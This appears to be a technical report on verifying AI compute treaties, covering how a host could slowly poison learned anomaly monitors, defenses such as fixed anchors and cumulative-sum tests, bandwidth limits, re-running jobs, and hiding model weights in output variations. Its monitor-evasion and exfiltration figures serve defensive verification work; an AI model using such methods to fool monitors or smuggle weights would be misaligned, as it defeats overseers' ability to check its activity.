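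The formula nD is exact for the fixed-weight method. Many real monitors would average the most recent n readings and drop the oldest. Kloft and Laskov consider this about equally insecure, but it is somewhat less secure in the example. The readings that drop out during the attack are honest ones near 55, so replacing them moves the center faster, and the host needs only about 511 hours. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that discards whichever old reading is most similar to the new one, which might be expected to preserve variety. The attack still progressed at a steady rate, and with many signals it progressed faster than against the fixed-weight method.

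These times assume that the host can hold every reading exactly at the edge. If its readings scatter by 5 points, half of those aimed at the edge will set off an alarm. To have an even chance of avoiding an alarm each week, the host would have to average only 1.8 points above the center, and the drift would then take about eight months. It could go faster by running unusually steady jobs.

Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed and warn that an attacker could poison the radius too if the detector relearned it. A monitor that recalculates both the average and the standard deviation has this weakness, because its host can widen the accepted range as well as move it, just as the host can when shaping the first baseline.

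### When other people supply some of the data

The outlook improves if the attacker controls only part of the incoming data. An earlier report by the same researchers, Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), treats the case in which a share v of new readings comes from the attacker and the rest from honest sources centered on the original average. Hostile readings push the center outward by a fixed amount. Honest readings pull it back, and the pull gets stronger as the center moves away. On average the two balance when

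v = (1 − v) × D, so D = v / (1 − v)

The attacker cannot expect to push the center beyond this distance, however long it continues. Random variation around it shrinks as the detector's memory grows. Turning the formula around gives the share the attacker needs:

v = D / (1 + D)

In the example, moving the center by two thirds of a radius corresponds to a v of 0.4. An attacker that supplies less than 40 percent of the data will fail even with unlimited time, apart from random variation. If it supplies 30 percent, it could raise the center by at most 6.4 points on average. If it supplies half, it could reach the required 10 points in about 13 weeks.

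Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on 2,950 ordinary requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of attack on such servers. The attacker needed to supply between about 5 and 15 percent of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack they calculated a critical share of 15.2 percent, and in simulation the attack failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16. Such small shares were enough because the web attacks were much closer to the edge of the accepted range than training is in the power example.

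In an inspection, a host that runs the whole facility supplies all the data, so v in the same formula is 1, the divisor 1 − v is zero, and there is no limit on how far the center can move. Pooling data from several facilities would not help if the same state controlled all of them. The inspectorate has to supply the honest share of the data itself or limit the movement by some other rule.

### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

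Researchers have also tried slow poisoning on the Abilene network monitor, which missed about 4 percent of simulated floods when its training data were clean. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, let the attacker increase the extra traffic slowly over several weeks, a strategy they call "Boiling Frog". A 5 percent weekly increase over three weeks gave the attacker a 50 percent chance of evading detection. A related paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, likewise reports that the gradual method needs much less added traffic and only moderately more time.

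A change of 5 percent in a week would attract little attention in a growing data center, because an honest operator might well increase its workload that fast after releasing a popular model. The exact figures apply only to Abilene and to the type of monitor tested there, which kept relearning both the average and the pattern of variation. The 2008 study also found that letting the monitor use more patterns to describe normal traffic gave no useful protection.

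### Water plants and a simulated chemical plant

Neural networks looked harder to poison at first. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large error signals unusual readings. Engineers retrain such detectors as a plant changes, usually on data that caused no alarm.

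The data came from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten attacks in which the attacker falsified a sensor reading, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank would overflow. They designed sequences of false readings that moved gradually toward each attack while the detector kept retraining.

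The detector resisted all ten attacks at full strength. Four got through when the researchers weakened them, but adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of these, and halving the alarm threshold blocked the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that the physical relations between readings make such a detector hard to manipulate. For example, a false report of a falling water level conflicts with an inflow meter that shows water still arriving.

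The 2022 extension of this work largely reversed the finding. Kravchik and colleagues retested seven of the ten attacks, using a simple method that moved the readings step by step from normal values toward the attack. The method hid all seven from a detector that examined two moments at a time, and six of the seven from detectors that examined longer sequences. No successful run needed more than 39 poisoned samples, and several needed only one.

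The researchers changed several things between the studies, which may explain much of the difference. They rebuilt the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, and some became milder. In 2020, for instance, one attack set a water-level reading to 1.8 on a scale where normal readings ended at 1. In 2022 the same attack moved the reading by no more than the full normal range. The reversal shows that one research team's failure to poison a detector is not enough reason to trust it.

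Kravchik and colleagues also simulated a chemical plant with automatic controls. This was a harder target because the controls reacted to each false reading and changed the rest of the plant. Unless the attacker predicted those reactions, the poisoned samples would set off the alarm or shut the plant down too early. After 4 to 11 poisoned samples, three of the four attacks caused no alarms. In the fourth, alarms fell from 349 to 71 and came only just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

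In both studies the attacker controlled sensors, not the plant. An inspected host cannot falsify a sealed meter, but it decides what work the machines do. Related sensors no longer give the protection they gave in 2020, because real jobs produce power, heat and network traffic that stay consistent with one another as the workload gradually changes. No independent control system counteracts these changes. The host does have to run and pay for real work, whereas a false reading costs almost nothing. None of these experiments used data-center telemetry, so the speed of a real drift attack there is unknown.

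In the 2022 study, a lower alarm threshold and a longer sequence both made poisoning harder, and the longer sequence reduced overall detection performance only slightly. Running a short-sequence detector and a long-sequence detector together worked better than either alone. For the larger of two artificial attacks, the attacker needed 62 poisoned samples against the pair, compared with 8 against the short-sequence detector and 5 against the long-sequence one. Poison designed for the autoencoder also failed in all 70 tests against a different type of neural network, though it reduced that network's error.

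An inspectorate could therefore run two dissimilar detectors and update them on different schedules, but this would probably only slow a patient host. Kravchik and colleagues observed that, with unlimited time, their methods could get almost any artificial attack accepted. They added that unlimited time is usually impractical for an attacker, because ordinary changes in a plant gradually undo the poisoning and a human operator is more likely to notice a long attack. A host can keep those changes from undoing its poisoning, and it has no reason to report itself.

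### A fixed anchor and a cap on total movement

A more dependable defense is an anchor, a fixed and verified reference that the inspectorate compares with every later baseline. The best anchor is the first baseline that passed the tests of tolerated violation and on-site calibration. Inspectors store its raw readings, alarm level and challenge workload results, and never update them. The working baseline can adapt to the site, but only within a set distance of the anchor.

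The limit has to apply to total movement, because a rule that lets the center rise by only half a point a month still allows 6 points in a year and 12 in two. For the example site, with 5,000 chips, the table shows the tolerated violation that different totals would permit if ordinary work stayed at 55 and the host added training up to the new limit. As before, a tolerated violation is the largest week-long run with an even chance of passing.

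| Rise in the center above the anchor | Alarm level | Full-power training hours missed | Operations tolerated in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 2% | 2 × 10^22 |
| 2 points | 72 | 5% | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 4.5 points | 74.5 | 14% | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 points | 80 | 50% | 1.4 × 10^23 |

An inspectorate can derive the cap from the treaty limit. With the limit of 10^23 operations a week and the 2-point margin used earlier, the alarm level cannot exceed 74.5, so the center may rise by 4.5 points in total. Any further rise would require a new calibration, whatever the explanation.

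Another way to limit the center's movement is to mix readings from the anchor into every update. If the host's new data make up only 20 percent of the detector's training data, v is 0.2, and by Kloft and Laskov's formula the host can move the center by at most a quarter of a radius, or 3.75 points. But an honest host whose average rose by 10 points through ordinary growth would keep triggering false alarms, because the center would rise by only 2. A plain cap is easier to explain in a treaty, and it lets the monitor adapt fully to small changes.

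The anchor should cover relations between signals as well as averages. A host might keep power near 55 while gradually replacing customer requests with training, which would reduce traffic in and out of the building. Average power would never approach its cap, so inspectors would need a separate limit on the change in traffic at a given level of power, or a joint limit based on the Mahalanobis distance from the anchor.

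### Testing and delaying each update

Kloft and Laskov propose another safeguard, which uses the false alarm rate. As an attacker drags the center toward an attack, ordinary readings on the opposite side start to fall outside the accepted range. If the system rejects too large a share of ordinary readings, it returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating. They suggest holding new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate this share reliably.

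In a data center, the inspectorate should make this check on the anchor's archived readings, because the host chooses the new readings and can ensure that they all fit the new center. With the center at 65, the detector would accept readings from 50 to 80 and reject about 16 percent of the anchor's inference hours as too low. If the inspectorate allowed the detector to reject at most 1 percent of those hours, the center could rise only to about 58.4. The check works only if the detector rejects low readings as well as high ones. If a monitor had only an upper alarm level, raising that level would reduce false alarms, and an inspector could mistake this for an improvement.

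A longer delay would give inspectors time to investigate. Suppose that new readings enter the baseline only after 60 days. The host can hold the site at 70 during that time, but it cannot go higher because the center stays at 55. After 60 days, the stored readings of 70 begin to raise the center, which reaches 65 about 46 days later. The attack takes about 106 days instead of 28.

During the wait, the inspectorate can make unannounced recordings, compare electricity bills and ask for job logs. If it finds a problem, it deletes the stored data before the monitor learns from them. It should also keep a dated copy of every version of the monitor, so that it can return to one from before the drift began and run the archived readings through it. The delay only postpones the attack if nobody examines the stored data.

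The delay also burdens honest hosts, whose monitors will be out of date for two months after every change. Inspectors could shorten the wait when they have confirmed the reason for the change, such as the installation of new chips.

### Adding up small deviations

An ordinary alarm considers each reading separately, so it can miss a long series of readings that are all slightly high. A cumulative-sum test adds up the excess. Each day, the inspectorate calculates

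S today = S yesterday + (today's average − anchor average − k)

and sets S to zero if the result is negative. The allowance k lets small deviations pass. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen level h.

In the example, the anchor average is 55, k is 1 and h is 20. The site's daily average rises steadily by 10 points over 28 days, or about 0.36 points a day. Without random variation, S changes as follows.

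| Day | Daily average above the anchor | S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 16.8 |
| 13 | 4.6 | 20.4 |

The alarm sounds on day 13, when the daily average is still below 60 and most hourly readings are well under 70. The fastest drift attack would set it off sooner. A host that jumped straight to the edge of the accepted range would add more than 14 to S each day and trigger the alarm on the second day.

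The inspectorate has to compare readings with the anchor. If it subtracted the detector's moving center instead, the host could stay within the allowance by raising its readings slowly enough for the center to keep up. With a fixed weight of one in 1,000 for each hourly reading, the host could raise them by 0.024 points a day without ever making S grow, for a gain of 10 points in about 14 months. A test against the anchor would detect the same rise after about 12 weeks, when the readings had risen by 2 points.

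Random variation makes the exact day uncertain and causes some false alarms. If hourly readings have the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, daily averages scatter by almost 3 points. By a standard approximation, an honest site with no trend would then set off this alarm once every two to four years. Unless the inspectorate corrected for weekly cycles and hot summers, they would make false alarms more common. A larger h reduces false alarms but delays detection.

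The test also has a tolerated violation, because S grows only through random variation when a host stays less than 1 point above the anchor. On the example site, 1 point of rated power runs 50 chips, which perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a week and 6 × 10^23 in a year. If the treaty limits the total computation in a single long run, the inspectorate has to add up this allowance over the whole period that concerns it. A smaller k would reduce the allowance but cause more false alarms.

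### When the growth is honest

If new customers raised a company's daily averages by the same amount, the alarm would also go off on day 13. The test detects only a change in the average, so no choice of k or h can distinguish customer growth from covert training. The alarm should therefore start an inquiry, without implying an accusation.

Updates should stop at once so that the disputed readings cannot enter the baseline during the inquiry. The host then explains the increase, and the inspectorate compares the explanation with customer and job records, as it did for the first baseline. The inspectorate can also check whether outside traffic has grown with power. If power has risen by 10 points and traffic hasn't changed, a claim of new customers needs more support.

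Some legitimate growth will not produce more outside traffic. The operator may be using AI agents to work on its own software, or its new model may generate more text internally before each answer. In those cases, inspectors would need job logs, access to some of the code, or unannounced checks on the machines involved.

The inquiry cannot last long, because if the site's average has really reached 65, the old alarm level produces about 27 false alarms a week. A treaty might give the host a week to answer and the inspectorate three more weeks to verify the answer. Both sides need a deadline, because otherwise a host could delay until inspectors got used to ignoring the alarms, and an unfriendly inspectorate could use an unresolved alarm to disrupt a rival's business.

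The inspectorate should not raise the alarm level automatically, even when it has fully verified the explanation. An honest site averaging 65 needs an alarm level near 80 to keep false alarms rare, and that level would miss half the hours of training at 80. If the host later lost those customers, or moved them to another building, it could use the freed capacity covertly. The inspectorate should test the new baseline as it tested the first one, by the size of the violation it would let through. If the baseline fails, the host could move the additional work to separately metered machines or accept closer inspection of the whole site.

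### Fresh calibration after declared changes

Large changes should not enter the baseline through gradual updates. The treaty could require the host to declare in advance any new chips, new cooling, major software change, new principal model, or large transfer of customers from another site. Inspectors would then recalibrate the monitor with their own challenge workloads and create a new anchor. The gradual updates would have to account only for small changes, so the cap on the baseline's total movement could be tight.

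New chips make this particularly important, because an old anchor can become misleading even when power stays the same. If the replacements perform twice as many operations for the same energy, the host can hide twice as much training in the 6.3 points of extra load tolerated at an alarm level of 74.5, about 1.5 × 10^23 operations a week. More efficient cooling also lowers the reading on a building's main meter for every job, so the host can add covert work without raising the total. The inspectorate should therefore recalculate the cap in operations after each hardware change, and repeat a few challenge workloads between calibrations to detect undeclared changes.

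A host could also try to raise the baseline gradually over several calibrations. If four successive calibrations each raised the center by 3 points, the alarm level would go from 70 to 82, and the monitor would miss about two thirds of full-power training hours. Each calibration might look reasonable beside the last, so the inspectorate should compare each one with the first, using the same challenge workloads. If the monitor's readings for those workloads have also risen by 3 points, the site offset has changed and the alarm level can move with it. If the readings have stayed the same, the rise comes from the work the host has chosen to run and should count toward the cap on total movement.

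## Checks that need no learned baseline

An inspectorate could avoid poisoned baselines by not learning normal behavior from the host. Critics of learned monitors can argue that every safeguard, including outside reference data and a cap on drift, leaves the host some influence. Kimpson adds that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behavior is open-ended.

These checks rely on engineering limits and arithmetic rather than a record of what the site usually does. An inspectorate can restrict the data that groups of chips exchange, re-run a sample of the host's jobs, or account for every hour the chips worked. But each check depends on at least one number that somebody has to set, and the host can often influence that number.

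### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

Bandwidth limits work because groups of chips must combine their corrections after each training step, while in inference each copy of the model can answer its own requests without communicating with the others. An inspectorate can therefore let the chips in a small group, or pod, exchange data at full speed while restricting the pod's connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart give a pod of 128 chips as an example.

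Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At two bytes per parameter, the corrections for one training step come to 1.34 terabytes. A machine that sends and receives that much every 10 seconds needs

2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second

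A 72-chip pod running inference might produce 10,000 tokens a second on each chip. At two bytes per token, it needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second

Training therefore needs almost 200,000 times as much.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then built a prototype under the supervision of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. They connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them.

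| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Text inference | About 10 kilobytes a second on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Video generation | Below 1 megabyte a second |
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Training with DiLoCo | Mostly none, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |

DiLoCo, a method for training over slow connections, served as the attempt to cheat. Each of the two machines trained alone for 500 steps before they combined their results. This reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but an alarm set at 1 megabyte a second would still detect the traffic spikes.

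A hard limit would stop the traffic instead of reporting it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose 1 megabyte a second for their setup and expect a reasonable limit to slow training by a prohibitive factor, such as 100. Their traffic totals suggest the factor depends heavily on the training method. At 1 megabyte a second, ordinary training's 10 terabytes would take 116 days to transfer, compared with about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes a second. DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. The limit would slow ordinary training about 2,000-fold, but a run using DiLoCo would take only about 20 times as long as unrestricted ordinary training. A host could cut the traffic further by combining results less often than every 500 steps.

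Training methods for slow connections are still improving. *SPICE* (2026) describes one in which copies of a model exchange only some of their parameters. In tests on eight chips with restricted connections, it trained faster than the methods it was compared with at every bandwidth, and its advantage grew as bandwidth fell. The larger of the two test models had 551 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-R1's, so the result is better evidence of where research is heading than of an immediate way around a bandwidth limit.

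The prototype would not stop a determined state. Its monitoring software ran on the machines under inspection, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to falsify. A treaty would need separate network devices that physically restrict the traffic, and inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and radios. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype limiter in network hardware.

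### A vendor's estimate for frontier models

The largest claimed slowdown comes from Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system. Its *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes grouping chips into pods of 72. Each pod would have enough memory to run the largest current model but not to train one ten times larger, and could send and receive 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second. A router would assign every request to a random pod, so that pods could not easily pass intermediate results to one another.

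The company estimates that under these restrictions, training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take at least 350 times as long, or 350 times as many chips, and it considers a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 more likely. By the same calculations, the slowdown might fall to only about 25 times if the operator could choose which pods share a router. An AI model produced the calculations, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it.

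The estimate does not cover models that fit in one pod. By Lucid Computing's figures, a pod can perform 2.88 × 10^17 training operations a second, or 1.7 × 10^23 in a week. A pod could therefore exceed the limit of 10^23 operations a week used in the earlier examples without sending anything outside. This makes bandwidth limits better suited to a treaty aimed at the largest models than to one that restricts training at modest sites.

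### How much bandwidth honest inference needs

The inspectorate still has to set the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default of 1 to 10 megabits a second between machines. Traffic in their image test peaked at about 5.6 megabits a second, so a limit at the lower end of that range would have interfered with honest work. They would let a host negotiate a higher limit if it could show that its inference needed one.

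Lucid Computing instead started from the most text a pod could read, which comes to 5 or 6 megabytes a second with packaging. It raised this to 30 to 60 megabytes a second to allow for requests full of images, then at least doubled that to set a limit of 125. The estimated slowdown is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit ten times higher would reduce the slowdown from 350 to 35.

This gives the host a reason to exaggerate its needs. It could demonstrate an unusually image-heavy service, or spread one model over several pods so that ordinary inference produced a lot of traffic between them. The tactic resembles a shaped baseline, but here the inspectorate can calculate how much each concession would weaken the check. It can also run similar public models on its own machines to see how much bandwidth they need. Once set, the limit does not change with the host's behavior.

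Exceptions to the limit are harder to control. Loading a new model onto a pod exceeds the limit, so it needs an exemption, which a host could use to move training results between pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending model files through a server the inspectorate trusts, which would check them before they reach the pod.

### Recording traffic and re-running jobs

A more thorough check tests the host's account of individual jobs. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, proposes the following procedure:

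1. Network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, turn everything entering or leaving a group of machines into hashes and send only the hashes to the inspectorate. The host receives a copy through a glass splitter in the cable and can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
2. The host keeps the original data and a list of the jobs it says it ran.
3. Later, the inspectorate picks hashes at random. The host has to produce data that match them, along with the model and settings it used.
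4. Isolated computers inside the data center re-run the job, compare the result with the recorded output, and check whether the job was allowed.
5. Only a short verdict leaves the building.

The hashes commit the host to its records before it knows which ones the inspectorate will choose, so it can't prepare an honest version of only those. The host fails a check if it can't produce data that match the hash. About 3,000 successful checks would show with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of the records are false, however large the site.

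Scher and Thiergart envisioned re-running jobs in a data center that both sides trusted. Cankaya doubts that rival states could trust the same chips. In this design, the host, the inspectorate and a third party would each rely on their own computers, which would all receive the same inputs. The system would release a verdict only if all the computers produced the same one.

### Why Cankaya rejects aggregate measures

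Re-running is more intrusive than measuring a site's ratio of training to inference. Cankaya considers such aggregate measurements insufficient because an agreement may regulate what the computation is for. The agreement might allow companies to deploy only approved models, forbid their use in covert influence campaigns, or require that the models' reasoning stay readable. The hardest violation Cankaya considers is running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which need not change the ratio.

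The argument is less persuasive for a treaty that limits only the size of training runs, because such a treaty regulates the total. But the inspectorate would still need to know which jobs were training, and a host could mislabel them. Re-running a sample of jobs would test the labels.

### How far two honest runs may differ

A re-run may not reproduce the original output exactly, even if the host is honest. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in inference this order often depends on how many requests a server is handling at once, as well as on its software and chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that returns 0 on an Nvidia L40S chip and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100.

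If the inspectorate demanded an exact match, it could accuse honest hosts. But any tolerance lets a cheating host hide information in the small variations it permits. This matters because the taps on outside connections are meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving unnoticed, and they do not prevent the training itself.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In their worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

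200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A site with 5,000 chips would need about three months.

If the inspectorate set the tolerance by comparing repeated runs on the host's machines, the host could also shape the tolerance as it could shape a baseline, though on a smaller scale. It could make those runs vary more than necessary by mixing chip models or using software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

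Requiring exact reproducibility would remove the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common inference software can give identical results if the operator logs the right information and avoids certain operations. Cankaya also reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips in software, so the inspectorate might not need the same hardware. The log must include the chip model, the exact AI model, how the host divided that model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. Only the last changes during normal operation.

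The method is not ready for a treaty. Cankaya's emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has optimized for speed, and *DiFR* notes that real services often combine custom software with several types of chip. A treaty could require hosts to use reproducible software, but some would have to redesign their systems.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running can show that the declared jobs were genuine, but not that they were the only ones. Chip-hour accounting addresses this by checking whether the verified jobs explain nearly all the time the chips were active. Baker and colleagues calculate

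chip-hours accounted for = operations in verified jobs ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak speed)

The 5,000 chips in the earlier example provide 3.36 million chip-hours in four weeks. At 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. If the limit is 10^23 operations a week, a violation over four weeks would take at least 280,000 chip-hours. To rule this out, the verified jobs have to account for about 92 percent of the total chip-hours.

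The share of peak speed is the hardest figure to estimate. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Suppose the inspectorate assumes 40 percent, but the host has improved its software and secretly reaches 50. Declared jobs that appear to fill the whole month would take only 80 percent of it. The host could use the remaining 672,000 chip-hours to perform 1.2 × 10^24 prohibited operations, three times the limit.

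A host therefore benefits from appearing inefficient when inspectors measure its jobs. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high share to prevent this, but that causes false alarms. If the inspectorate assumed 50 percent and an honest host reached only 40, a fifth of its chip-hours would seem to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best performance achievable in practice and helping less efficient hosts reach it. Reference machines can supply that figure without the host's involvement, but they can't reveal an improvement only the host has discovered.

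### Why a power meter does not settle the account

A power meter measures operations only indirectly, through the energy they use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. The energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format. Even within one 16-bit format it varied twofold, depending largely on the values the chip was multiplying.

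The inspectorate has to allow for the most expensive honest version of the declared work. A cheating host runs the cheapest version and spends the difference on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × declared operations + slack in overhead energy] ÷ cost of one hidden operation

Energy use is expressed per operation, and the overhead includes idle power and cooling. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work occupies 42 percent of the machine's capacity, and the host uses the other 58 percent for hidden work in an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast as the declared format. The host can then hide up to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the computation the machine could perform in the declared format.

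That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that every uncertainty favors the host at once. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. Under the strictest conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, which include re-running the declared work at known settings, the upper bound fell to 0.059. At the example site, that share of peak capacity would be about 1.8 × 10^23 operations a week, still above the limit of 10^23.

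Baker and colleagues describe another method, which counts only the chip-hours whose readings match the expected pattern of a verified job. This method is close to a learned baseline, because the inspectorate has to record or calculate the patterns. Baker and colleagues also warn that a host might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern.

### Readiness and intrusiveness

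| Check | State of development | What the host has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits | Small prototypes using mostly existing equipment | Separate pods, network devices and searches for hidden connections, but no access to code |
| Recording and re-running | Detailed designs and tests of some parts | Taps, extensive logs, and isolated computers that process its models, code and customers' data |
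| Chip-hour accounting | Formulas and measurements on individual chips | Meters on its servers, plus some way to verify its declared jobs |
| Learned monitor | Tests on single machines | Sensors, a calibration period and some challenge workloads |

Bandwidth limits could probably come into use first. They would still burden hosts, and Lucid Computing's version would be especially disruptive because its pods could only run inference. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, a computer outside the pod would have to do it and send the result back as a new request.

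Re-running could provide much stronger evidence, but its security problems are harder. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their recording device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya wants a full system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Neither figure accounts for the political difficulty of letting a rival's computers process secret models. Cankaya says there is practically no tolerance for leaks from those computers, since even a few bits could matter.

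### The case for keeping a learned monitor

A monitor can partly cover the gaps in each of these checks. Training inside one pod doesn't cross the bandwidth limit, but it changes the power drawn by the chips. A re-run may happen weeks after the original job, while a monitor can react at once. With a complete and honest reference, Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference, typically three seconds after the first training step. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a secret improvement in efficiency, which would distort chip-hour accounting, might show up as an unexpected physical pattern.

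Even an imperfect monitor can make a violation take longer, because disguises like those that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slow training down.

Alarms would also help inspectors choose which jobs to re-run. Suppose one record in 1,000 is false, and the monitor flags 1 percent of all records, including 80 percent of the false ones. Then 8 percent of the flagged records would be false. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a false record, inspectors would need to check 36 flagged records at random, compared with about 3,000 from the whole archive.

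An alarm would still justify an inquiry but would not prove a violation. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, and it flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model. A treaty could make alarms easier to interpret by requiring hosts to declare every type of work, so that any undeclared work would be a violation. At a busy site with many models, however, inspectors would have to record many workloads, and Kimpson did not test how the method would scale.

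A poisoned monitor may fail to raise an alarm, so the inspectorate should keep drawing random samples from the whole archive, including records the monitor never flagged. A host that poisons the baseline then removes an early warning but leaves the other checks intact. Governments might still cut re-runs to save money after several years without alarms, so the treaty should set a minimum number of re-runs that does not depend on the monitor.
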